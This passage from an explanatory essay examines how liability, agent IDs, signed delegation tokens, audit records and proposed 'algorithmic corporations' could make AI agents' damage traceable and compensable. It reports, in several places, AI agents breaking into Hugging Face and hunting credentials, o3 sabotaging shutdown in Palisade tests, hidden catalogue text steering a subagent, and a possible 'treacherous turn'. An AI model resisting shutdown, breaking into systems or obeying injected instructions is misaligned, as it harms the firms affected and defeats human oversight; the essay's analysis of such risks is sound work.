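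American courts would have to change their rules first. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve punitive awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts could make the change themselves but prefers legislation, so that companies know the rules in advance.

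The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening before larger ones. If the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, unless the court increased the award to make up the difference. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly when smaller accidents are unlikely. Most deployers also could not pay a $2 billion award, so he would require developers to buy more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increased. A developer that could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to do without it could not deploy the model.

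### Presuming that directors were careless

Kanojia, in *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, would keep limited liability for shareholders and put more pressure on directors. If an AI system did something that would normally make a human officer liable for breaching a duty to the company, the court would presume that the directors were negligent. Directors could rebut that presumption by showing that they had assessed the risks, installed technical controls and arranged for staff to report problems to senior managers. The board would also have to review regular audits of the company's AI systems.

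Kanojia argues that the proposal leaves *Salomon* intact, because limited liability was never meant to excuse directors from supervising the technology they choose. He opposes making AI systems legal persons, because an AI without assets would become a "liability sink" that shielded the people who decided to use it.

The presumption could matter even to a company with only $10,000, because a director who might have to sell a house would have a stronger reason than the company to approve the $15,000 precaution. But the supplier could not rely on the presumption as Kanojia describes it, because directors generally owe these duties to their company and not to outsiders. A legislature would have to extend the presumption to ordinary negligence claims.

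Kanojia would also let a company limit its financial exposure from AI systems in advance. If the limit applied to victims' claims, it would recreate the judgment-proof problem for companies that could afford to pay. With a limit of $200,000, even a large retailer would have an expected liability of only $4,000 and would skip the precaution.

One advantage of a presumption of negligence over ordinary negligence and strict liability is that it encourages record-keeping. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating their products, because anything they find may help a claimant. He thinks strict liability could make this worse, since a company would gain less from proving that it had been careful. Under Kanojia's rule, directors would struggle to rebut the presumption without records of their controls and risk assessments.

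## How can an action be traced through copies and subagents to a person?

Liability rules help the supplier only if it can connect the damage to a company. Its log shows many actions under one login, and the subagent that overwrote the records no longer exists. Engineers and lawyers have proposed giving agents identifiers and signed credentials so that an outsider can trace an action back through the delegation chain. Ordinary websites already use much of the technology. Keeping the trail intact is difficult when an agent creates a second agent, which then creates a third.

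### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. A court can't ask whether someone was careless until it knows whose agent acted, though thin identity doesn't settle whether that person did anything wrong. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist thin identity. Anyone who uses an agent risks a lawsuit, so even careful users have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace.

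Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another. Arbel and colleagues insist that a thick identifier must stay attached to a set of AI processes that pursue the same coherent goals, because they want the law to penalise AI agents directly and penalising the wrong agent would not deter anyone.

They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. Treating these twins as two people helps them escape punishment, and the law can deter them only by punishing both.

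Arbel and colleagues cite a Brazilian paternity case that posed a version of this problem. A DNA test couldn't establish which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

The retailer's twelve copies are like the twins who share the same aims. If someone deleted the saucepan copy as a punishment, the purchasing agent could start another and the order would still go through. The freight agent is more like the Betty who doesn't care about Anna, because it works for another firm and may lose nothing when the retailer's copies are punished.

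The case for thick identity depends on whether AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent that changes its plan when a tool is slow or expensive will also change it when a fine would get in the way of its goal. In their online simulation, language models adjust their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. This is some evidence that agents respond to penalties, but a model that reacts to a simulated penalty may not react to a real one that arrives months after its process has ended. The supplier doesn't need to settle this question, because thin identity is enough for a claim against the retailer.

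### Where to attach an identifier

A car has one chassis, so the manufacturer knows where to stamp the identification number. For an AI agent, there are at least five things an identifier could be attached to, and copying the agent causes problems with all of them.

| The ID attaches to | What it reveals | What it misses once the agent copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which model acted, and so which developer to ask about a defect | Thousands of customers run the same weights, and the saucepan copy's subagent ran on different ones |
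| Instance | Which running process acted | The process may last only minutes, and its replacement starts with a clean record |
| Task | Which job the action belonged to, even if several models worked on it | Agents divide and redefine tasks as they go, and the freight agent may work on many customers' tasks at once |
| Credential | Whose permission the agent used | All twelve copies had the same login, and any of them could pass it on |
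| Group | Who started the agents | Agents from different groups may join forces later |

Most of these IDs would not have identified the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a group. The agents began as separate test runs, so an ID based on who started which agent would have connected them all to OpenAI but would not have shown which ones were working together. An ID based on weights would have grouped the attackers with the instances that refused to take part. The attackers shared a goal that they picked up after they started.

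The choice also matters outside the courtroom. Some AI systems try to avoid being switched off, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly to reduce this behaviour. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise will work only if the goals belong to the weights. If each conversation has its own goals, ending it is still a shutdown, even if the weights are preserved.

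An identifier cannot reliably track an AI system's goals, because nobody can yet determine a running system's goals with confidence. The practical proposals instead attach the identifier to something easier to observe and link it to the rest.

### What an agent ID contains

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attach the ID to the instance, which for most purposes means one user's session with the system. The ID holds a set of attributes and a unique identifier, which could be a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes might include the developer's published description of the model, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one created or that created it. The subagent's ID would therefore lead to the saucepan copy, and the copy's ID to the purchasing agent.

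The company that runs the AI system for its users would issue the ID, because it can usually see when a new instance starts. A session would keep its ID if the user closed and reopened it. If the user asked for a second answer and continued from both, each branch would get an ID linked to the original. If a customer trained the model further, the resulting model would get a new system code linked to the old one.

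An ID is useful only if others can verify it. Encrypted connections protect against someone altering an ID in transit, and digital signatures protect against someone forging one in a respectable company's name. Stopping someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent is harder, and requires a secure link between the ID and the particular messages its agent sends.

Chan and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates subagents, possibly at several AI companies, and each subagent gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could perhaps do the same by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save them time.

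A scammer has no reason to present an ID voluntarily, and an honest user has little, so whoever deals with the agent would have to demand one. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs before an AI system makes a large payment, telephone companies could require them before connecting a call, and online services could slow down any agent that lacked one. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments of this kind, in which agents without IDs are still allowed access.

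Chan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their scheme. A user can break the link between two instances by pasting the contents of one session into another. People can lend their IDs to others. If someone steals an ID, the police may accuse its owner, so an ID should never be the only evidence. The scheme also assumes that a company runs the AI for its users, so the retailer, which runs a licensed model itself, would have to obtain IDs some other way. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates, but leave the details to others.

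The attributes may also be wrong. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the description it published with the first. An outside certifier may not solve this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its seal were less trustworthy than websites without it.

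The follow-up paper also separates the agent's ID, which shows which instance acted, from what it calls identity binding. Binding means checking who a person or company is and then linking them to an agent or its actions. It can also link people or companies other than the user, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work or an insurer that covers it.

### Replacing the shared login

Many services already use OAuth, a system that lets people share access without sharing a password. For example, when a traveller allows a calendar app to read their flight bookings, the airline gives the app a token, a digital pass for that purpose only. These tokens are of limited use for tracing because, as Chan and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, they can't connect an agent's activity at one service with its activity at another, or connect subagents to the agent that created them.

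*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the system so that a service can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do. The user already has an ID token from a login provider such as Google. The agent gets its own ID token, which describes the agent and its limitations. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to both ID tokens and sets out the agent's permissions, when they expire and where to check whether the user has cancelled them.

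The permissions have to be in a form that ordinary software can enforce. "Tidy up the stock lists" is too vague for that, but software can enforce read-only access to one table even if someone tricks the agent. South and colleagues propose that users describe what they want in plain language, an AI system translate it into precise rules, and the users approve the result. They acknowledge that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

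They would treat requests between agents in a similar way. The receiving agent would state precisely what it believed it could do, and the user or the sending agent would approve that statement before work began. If the subagent had replied "read and overwrite the stock list", the saucepan copy could have objected.

### A delegation chain with spending limits

The retailer could replace its shared login with such tokens. It would start with a root key, which is a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them but not to create them. The retailer would keep the private key in secure hardware that its agents can't read. A login provider that has checked the company's registration would confirm that the public key belongs to the retailer.

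The retailer uses the private key to sign a token for the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent has its own pair of keys and signs a narrower token for each copy, and the saucepan copy does the same for its subagent. Every token lists the public key of the agent that may use it and includes the token above it.

| Token holder | Signed by | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
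| Purchasing agent | Retailer | Read approved suppliers' stock lists and catalogues, order from those suppliers, create copies and subagents | $600,000 | 8 hours |
| Saucepan copy | Purchasing agent | Read one approved supplier's stock list and catalogue, order from that supplier, create subagents | $50,000 | 1 hour |
| Subagent | Saucepan copy | Read that supplier's stock list and catalogue | $0 | 10 minutes |

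*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, would require the supplier to check the entire chain and confirm that no agent granted more authority than it had. It also recommends time limits and allows a maximum chain length. According to the draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), the supplier should be able to check for itself because, with existing tokens, often only the issuer's own policy stops a later step from exceeding the authority of an earlier one, and an outside company has to trust the issuer to enforce it.

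When the subagent asks to overwrite a record, the supplier's server first makes it prove that it holds the private key matching its token. The server then follows the signatures up to the retailer's root key and checks that every token is still valid and grants no more permissions than the one above it. The chain passes these checks, but the token permits only reading, so the server refuses the request and logs it with the time and the full chain. This keeps the supplier's system running and prevents the $2 million loss.

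A read-only login would also have prevented the accident. But the saucepan copy needed to place orders, so the retailer would have had to set up separate logins for agents that didn't exist until the job was under way. With tokens, the copy can issue a suitable credential when it creates the subagent.

Spending limits are harder to check than permissions because the copies' spending adds up. If the purchasing agent gave each of its twelve copies a limit of $600,000, no copy's limit would exceed the agent's own, and every chain would pass the check, but together the copies could spend $7.2 million. No supplier would notice, because each would see only its own orders. The example avoids this by dividing the budget into twelve shares of $50,000 and tying each share to one supplier, which can keep its own running total. If a copy could buy from several suppliers, it would need a central count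 of its spending, and every supplier would have to check that count before accepting an order.

### Walking back from the damage

Tokens don't prevent a loss if the retailer grants too many permissions. For example, it might let the purchasing agent correct suppliers' stock records, and the saucepan copy and the subagent would both inherit this permission. The supplier's server would then accept the overwrite, and the system would fail.

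The supplier's investigators start with the log entry for the overwrite, which includes the subagent's token. The signature on that token matches the saucepan copy's key. The purchasing agent signed the copy's token, and the retailer signed the purchasing agent's. The login provider confirms who owns the root key. The investigators can do all this without the retailer's help, even though the subagent and the copy have ended. They also no longer need to look into the freight, customs and credit firms, because none of those firms' agents appears in the chain.

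The supplier now knows whom to sue, but not why the subagent overwrote the records. To find out, it needs the buyer's request and the briefs that the agents wrote. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that everyone involved keep records of their own part. The user's system would record requests and approvals, each agent would record its actions and delegations, and each outside service would record what it carried out. A shared reference would travel with the task so an investigator could join the records afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The traveller, a booking agency and an airline each had an agent handling the booking, and the joined records would show which agent went wrong.

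Kühlewind and Birkholz would store the records separately from the agent. They don't regard an agent's own log as proof, since whoever runs the agent could change it. An independent log could also issue receipts, so that a company couldn't later deny that a record had existed. These measures protect a record after someone has made it, but don't guarantee that it was true or complete. Comparing the record with the supplier's would expose a false account of what the subagent did in the ordering system, but not of what the copy told the subagent, because only the retailer's side saw that message.

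The saucepan copy could reduce this problem by putting a digital fingerprint of its brief in the subagent's token. The supplier would then have the fingerprint from the subagent's first connection. The retailer could still lose the brief, but it couldn't substitute a more favorable one, because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The chain proves that someone with the retailer's private key granted authority and that each agent passed on part of it. Blycha and colleagues say technical protocols can establish something close to this. The chain doesn't prove that the grant was legally valid, since a junior employee may have used the key without permission. Even then, the retailer might be liable under the rule on apparent authority.

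South and colleagues hope that verifiable delegation will make courts rely less on how an agent's authority appeared to an outsider, because the outsider could check it. Suppliers would also have more to do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to escape an error that the procedure would have caught. If the saucepan copy ordered 12,000 pans instead of 1,200, at $10 each, the order would come to $120,000, well over the copy's $50,000 limit. A supplier that had agreed to check limits and didn't might be unable to enforce the order.

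An employer can owe damages for careless work that it never authorised, so the retailer shouldn't expect to escape liability for an accident just because its token didn't permit what the subagent did.

A signature also can't show whether someone deceived the agent. If hidden text in a catalogue instructs the subagent to clear the stock list, and the subagent's token allows changes, the subagent presents a genuine token and makes a permitted request. To tell deception apart from a bad brief or a mistake by the model, an investigator needs to know what the subagent read and, if anyone stored it, the reasoning it wrote before acting.

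If the saucepan copy shares its private key with the subagent, everything the subagent does will be logged under the copy's name. The chain still ends at the retailer, so thin identity is preserved, but investigators can no longer tell which agent acted. Theft does more damage, because a stolen credential leads investigators to its owner rather than the thief. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident hunted for credentials. Tokens are therefore best for tracing agents that make mistakes while working within the system. To trace agents that break into it, investigators still have to rely on network records and the host's logs.

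### Where the standards stand

The chain in the retailer example is a design assembled from several proposals. *AI Identity* (2026), an April survey, found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that outsiders can verify cryptographically. It attributes this to OAuth being designed for a person who is present to give consent and one application that uses the permission at one service. When developers use OAuth for agents without changes, the agent either reuses the user's token, so the service can't tell the agent from the user, or gets a long-lasting key with far too much access.

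For the first step of a chain, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reasonably recommends a token that identifies both the user who delegated the task and the agent that acts. The supplier would then see the retailer and its purchasing agent as separate parties. The later steps, from agent to copy and from copy to subagent, need more work.

Most of that work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Flanagan (2026), a consultant on digital identity, reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 to re-examine old assumptions, including how directly a human is involved. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal does not make it a standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and many drafts on agents have no official standing.

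In November, at the IETF's 127th meeting, the OAuth group met jointly with a group that works on workload identity, which means giving a running program its own credentials rather than a person's. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Engineers had not always been precise about this, and the distinction becomes hard to ignore once an agent creates a subagent.

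The number of proposals is growing. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) identifies two independent ones that are both named AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. The workload identity group is also developing an AI Identity Management System. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a draft with authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, would let the platform that hosts an agent vouch for it with an identifier that the platform never reuses for another agent. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, and leaves delegation from a user, which the retailer needs, to other standards.

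Work on tracing has moved more slowly. In May, Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session called *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* on how to audit agents that act across several services. The IETF (2026) declined the request in July, but a session with the same name took place at the November meeting. When Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated the idea on IETF mailing lists, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked for guidance on what happens to a chain when one step relies on a browser cookie or a fixed key. The retailer's shared login is a step like this, and one such step is enough to break the trail.

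The boundary between companies is another weak point. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* notes that the supplier has to judge authority issued under the retailer's own root of trust, usually without an earlier agreement about that interaction. This is easier inside one company, which controls both the agents and the systems they use.

Companies are already selling or promoting products for identifying agents. Blycha and colleagues list Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the platforms for managing agents' identities within an organisation. Vouched, an identity company, has proposed a framework called MCPI, which includes agent IDs, delegation credentials and audit trails. Vouched demonstrated it in April to a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, according to the minutes in W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). The same minutes report that non-human agents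 were banned from a mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable individual. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a concept paper in 2026 on applying existing identity standards to software agents.

How much these methods cover depends on whether companies know which agents they have. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have unapproved agents at work, often without the directors' knowledge. An employee who connects such an agent to a supplier with a personal password bypasses the company's root key, and the supplier sees only the employee.

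### Privacy and the sealed name

A system that can trace every agent to a person can also be used to watch people. Flanagan gives the example of someone planning a trip, whose browsing history might show visits to several airlines, while their instructions to an agent might reveal a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Delegation tokens and audit records are meant to carry purposes and limits, so they could reveal more than browsing does, especially if several services recognised the same agent and shared their records.

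The login provider could observe even more, since it may learn about each service the agent visits. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies would use IDs to rank users and turn some away unfairly, and that governments would force AI companies to reveal who was behind an agent.

The main reply is that tracing an agent doesn't require publishing a name. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the user's identity and disclose it only for a proper reason, such as legal action. The supplier would see a valid chain that ended in a code. If the supplier suffered a loss, it could ask a court to order the intermediary to reveal the name, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Similarly, a pedestrian can write down a car's number plate without learning where the driver lives.

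This would be good enough for the supplier's claim for damages. Lawsuits take months, so a delay in learning the name does little harm as long as the intermediary keeps its records. The supplier also doesn't need the name to decide whether to accept an order because, as Flanagan points out, a service can confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who gave it.

The intermediary would still be an attractive target for hackers and governments, and Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to demand a name and on what grounds. South and colleagues discuss reducing how much anyone learns by giving an agent a different code at each service, and by using credentials that disclose only the necessary facts, such as that the agent has a $50,000 limit and that a company is responsible for it.

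But separate codes make it harder to spot an agent that malfunctions across several services. One benefit that Chan and colleagues claimed for IDs in 2024 was that these services could all report the agent, and the company running it would see the pattern and shut it down. Services that each know the agent by a different code can't tell that they're dealing with the same one. The intermediary could match the codes for them, but only by tracking where the agent goes, which is the surveillance the codes were supposed to prevent.

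The right balance probably differs between companies and private individuals. The retailer already puts its name on its orders, so it gives up little privacy by signing them. Someone who uses an agent to look for medical treatment or a new job gives up much more, and is less likely to cause a $2 million loss. Chan and colleagues would therefore attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, as when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure.

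## Should a group of agents be a legal entity with assets of its own?

A supplier can follow a delegation chain to the retailer, but the agents along the way own nothing that a court could take. Arbel and colleagues propose making the whole group of agents a company, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Like any company, it would own property, make contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name, but AI agents would run it.

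### How an A-corp would work

Every A-corp would have human owners, who would have to disclose that they own it. The owners would give a private key to an AI manager, such as the purchasing agent in the retailer example. Whoever holds that key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens with narrower powers to copies and subagents, much as in the delegation chain described earlier.

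The legal effect of a signature would change, because any action that an agent takes with the A-corp's certificate would count as the A-corp's own. When an employee does something far outside the job, an ordinary company can argue that the act was the employee's and not its own. An A-corp could not argue this, because courts would recognise no separate actor behind the certificate. If the subagent's token allowed changes and the subagent wiped the supplier's records, nobody would need to find the missing brief to establish whose act it was. The supplier would still have to show that the act was wrongful, for instance because it was careless.

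Under this rule, an action taken without the certificate would not count as the A-corp's. That makes sense for contracts, since it stops a stranger from spending the A-corp's money, but it leaves a gap for break-ins. A subagent that finds an administrator's password in a shared folder would log in with it and never show the certificate. A law on A-corps would need a second rule that makes the entity answer for whatever its agents do, whether or not they use the certificate.

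### Why its managers might be careful

Arbel and colleagues start from what they call the resource constraint thesis. An agent with almost any goal needs money, permissions and, above all, computing power, without which it can't run. If agents can get these resources only through an A-corp, and a court can take the A-corp's money when its agents do harm, the manager has a reason to prevent harm even if it doesn't care about the law or the victim.

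A manager can do more with helpers, so it has to decide how far to trust them. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of a model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the A-corp's key. If it handed over full control, the other copy might spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen, and no court would reverse the purchase, because it carried a valid certificate. The Istanbul copy might therefore start by letting the other copy look up taxis to the airport, and grant more permissions as it learned more. Even an agent with different goals could do a narrow job and, in return, use some of the A-corp's resources for its own purposes, as a kind of wage.

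Some managers would trust the wrong agents. Agents with competing goals would then rush to spend the A-corp's assets before the others did, and it would run out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose leading agents have similar goals. An outsider could treat such an A-corp as one agent without knowing how many instances it contained. They hope to achieve thick identity this way, without having to look inside any agent.

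### Whether the argument holds

The first question is whether a fine would matter to an agent. Besides their own simulation, Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems. In its initial tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added a warning that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. So some models act to keep themselves running, which is roughly the premise of the resource argument. But an agent that sabotages a shutdown to keep running might hide money from a court for the same reason.

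Timing is a bigger problem. The purchasing agent's goal was to restock the kitchenware range, and it finished within the hour. A judgment two years later would take money that this agent no longer needed. The threat of a judgment works better on an A-corp that runs a warehouse, because it needs this month's cash to buy next month's stock. Even there, the owner could pay out all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp, as Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, but if the owner doesn't, the agents have less to lose.

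Judging another agent's goals is also hard. Arbel and colleagues point to early evidence that models have some access to their own internal states, and reason that a manager that knows its own goals can infer an exact copy's goals. They accept that this would tell it little about another developer's model. Copies may diverge once they start work, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Two copies with identical goals might compete if each wants to be the one that helps the user.

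A manager can avoid much of this problem by granting few permissions, just as a shop owner can keep a stock clerk away from the safe without knowing the clerk's ambitions. This is the most convincing part of the argument, but it doesn't depend on agents owning anything. A retailer that had to pay the whole $2 million bill would have the same reason to insist on tokens with narrow permissions.

The weakest step is selection. It should quickly remove wasteful A-corps, because one whose agents overspend every week will soon be broke, but it is slow to remove those that risk rare accidents. Suppose 1,000 A-corps each hold $20,000, skip the $15,000-a-year precaution, and run the same 2% yearly risk of a $2 million loss. Suppose also that an accident bankrupts an A-corp and that owners withdraw any profits. After ten years about 817 would still be in business, and each would have saved $150,000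 by skipping the precaution. The other 183 would have caused $366 million of damage and paid less than $4 million of it. Competition would favour the careless A-corps, because they could charge less.

After a catastrophe, there may be no second round in which selection could operate. Arbel and colleagues list "catastrophic one-shot harms" among the objections they will address, but they never reply to that one directly. The closest they come is their answer to the fear of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to. They argue that A-corps would lead such an AI to build up its assets where courts can see and seize them. They also say that steady profits would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that gained from trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue. These are reasons to expect fewer attempts, but they don't help much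 if the first successful attempt leaves the courts and the other A-corps unable to respond.

### The kitchenware order through a thinly funded A-corp

Suppose the retailer forms an A-corp for its kitchenware purchasing and puts in $20,000. The retailer pays the suppliers' invoices itself, so the A-corp never holds much more than that. The purchasing agent manages the A-corp and gives the saucepan copy a token that is too broad. The copy passes the token's powers to the subagent, which overwrites the supplier's records.

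The supplier can now identify the defendant in minutes, and the A-corp can't blame the subagent. But the A-corp can pay only $20,000, or 1% of the loss, and it puts a corporate veil between the supplier and the retailer's other assets. The arrangement also weakens the claim that the retailer was careless with its login, because the software that manages a separate company now issues the permissions.

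Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability knowing that it might seem to undermine human accountability. They argue that making the owner pay deters nothing if the owner couldn't practicably have prevented the harm, and that people will be more willing to use A-corps if they get some protection in return. The first argument doesn't account for decisions that owners make before anything goes wrong. Even a retailer that can't supervise each copy decides whether to use agents, which model to license and how much money to put in.

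They also suggest that if limited liability turns out to be too generous, courts could pierce the corporate veil more readily and legislators could make owners liable without limit. They say courts can already hold owners liable on the ground of inadequate capital. But inadequate capital alone was not enough in *Walkovszky*, which they cite, so the supplier would probably need a new rule to reach the owners.

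### A capped fund instead of a company

Roman law dealt with a similar problem with slaves, who could not legally own anything, though many ran businesses for their owners. An owner could set aside a fund, called a peculium, for a slave to manage, and people who traded with the slave could claim against the owner up to the value of the fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "digital peculium" on this model, under which AI agents would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do.

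The fund wouldn't require anyone to treat an agent as a legal person, because the owner would remain the defendant. If a bank held the money in escrow, the owner couldn't withdraw it when problems arose. Suppliers could also check the amount before giving an agent access to their systems.

The Roman precedent gives less support to a digital peculium that caps liability for accidents. The Roman peculium limited only what an owner owed on a slave's contracts, and an owner who had ordered the transaction still owed the whole debt. If a slave damaged someone's property, the owner had to pay for the damage or hand over the slave to the victim. If a developer handed over the purchasing agent, the supplier would receive a file that the developer can reproduce for almost nothing.

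Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent could be subject to fines without having a vote, or could make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. Their main concern is agents with no owner. A program that earns enough to pay for its servers could keep running for years after its owner dies, and a rule that depends on finding a responsible human would then fail.

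Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if no owner comes forward to settle the claim, sell it. A court could similarly seize an agent's working capital or its registered right to trade. The comparison works for recovering money, but a ship is expensive and can be in only one harbour, whereas an agent may have copies elsewhere, as Leibo and colleagues recognise.

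### Companies that nobody owns

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows something close to a legal person run by software. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps using a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American company whose owners are called members:

1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
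2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software could be a simple broker of computing time, with a lawyer on retainer to respond if somebody sues. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern replies that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each would have a member, but no human would be in charge of either. The founder could also write an operating agreement that made it practically impossible for the remaining members to intervene.

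Bayern's reading has to hold in only one state, because other states would normally apply that state's law to the company's internal affairs. Legislators could still change the statutes, and a state could dissolve an individual company.

A memberless LLC would be worse for the supplier than an A-corp because it has no current owner to pursue. The supplier would have to show that the founder had been careless in setting it up, whereas an A-corp's owner is on record and might have to pay if a court pierced the veil. The table compares the arrangements, assuming the supplier proves its claim and the retailer is solvent.

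| Arrangement | Who owes the $2 million | What the supplier recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer runs the agents itself | Retailer | $2,000,000 |
| A-corp with $20,000 and limited liability | A-corp | $20,000 |
| The same A-corp, if a court pierces the veil | A-corp and retailer | $2,000,000 |
| Escrow fund of $250,000 that caps liability | Retailer, up to the amount of the fund | $250,000 |
| Memberless LLC with $20,000 | LLC | $20,000, unless the founder was at fault |

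### The case for a ban

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted that Bayern's technique could work but found it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest. Nobody can imprison an algorithm, and it can copy itself and sacrifice the copies. A company gives it a name under which to open accounts and hire people who don't know they are working for an algorithm. One commentator LoPucki cites suggested brokering assassinations as a line of business.

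In his second argument, LoPucki expects competition between governments to end in "no meaningful regulation at all". American states earn fees by registering companies, and a company can easily move to a state with looser rules. Most states will register a company without knowing who controls it. If one state required humans to own and control every company, the owners who most needed watching would register elsewhere.

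Arbel and colleagues, who describe LoPucki as favouring a ban, reply that A-corps would do the opposite of what LoPucki fears, because an A-corp ties agents to a disclosed human owner, whereas a ban would leave agents without any legal identity. To deal with competition between states, Arbel and colleagues would control access to American markets and to computing power, so an owner would gain little by registering in a lax jurisdiction.

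Such controls would have to be strong. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that many states don't require an LLC to disclose its owners, and that federal rules now exempt companies formed in the United States from reporting them. But LoPucki's argument about competition also weakens the case for a ban, because companies that can escape one state's disclosure rules by moving can escape its ban the same way. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a human director could sign whatever the software decided. Bayern thinks organisers willing to defy the law in some such way would be very hard to detect.

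### What legislators have done

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. By 2020 it had changed its position and said that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals and natural features in 2022. In 2024 Utah forbade its public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

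These laws might not stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, as it is for any business, and the AI would only make the company's decisions. House Bill 469, which Ohio legislators introduced in 2025, addressed AI control of companies more directly. As introduced, it would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Their owners and developers would answer for harm. The bill would rule out an A-corp formed in Ohio, but by Bayern's reasoning, it might not reach one that was formed in another state and did business in Ohio.

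Other laws already go some way towards the A-corp. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human but gives LLCs much more freedom. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which govern themselves partly or wholly through software. Arbel and colleagues consider A-corps a modest step from these statutes, but would drop the anonymity that these organisations often value.

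### Who would end up with the wealth

A different objection applies even if every A-corp obeys the law. A-corps that work faster and more cheaply than human firms would come to own more of the economy. People might then gradually lose influence, even if no AI seized power, because employers and governments would no longer depend on human work.

Arbel and colleagues respond that they expect AI to take over much human work with or without A-corps, and that without A-corps the profits may go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Taxing AIs might do less economic damage than taxing people, since people may work less when taxes rise and AIs may not. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or limit how large they grow until they have a good record.

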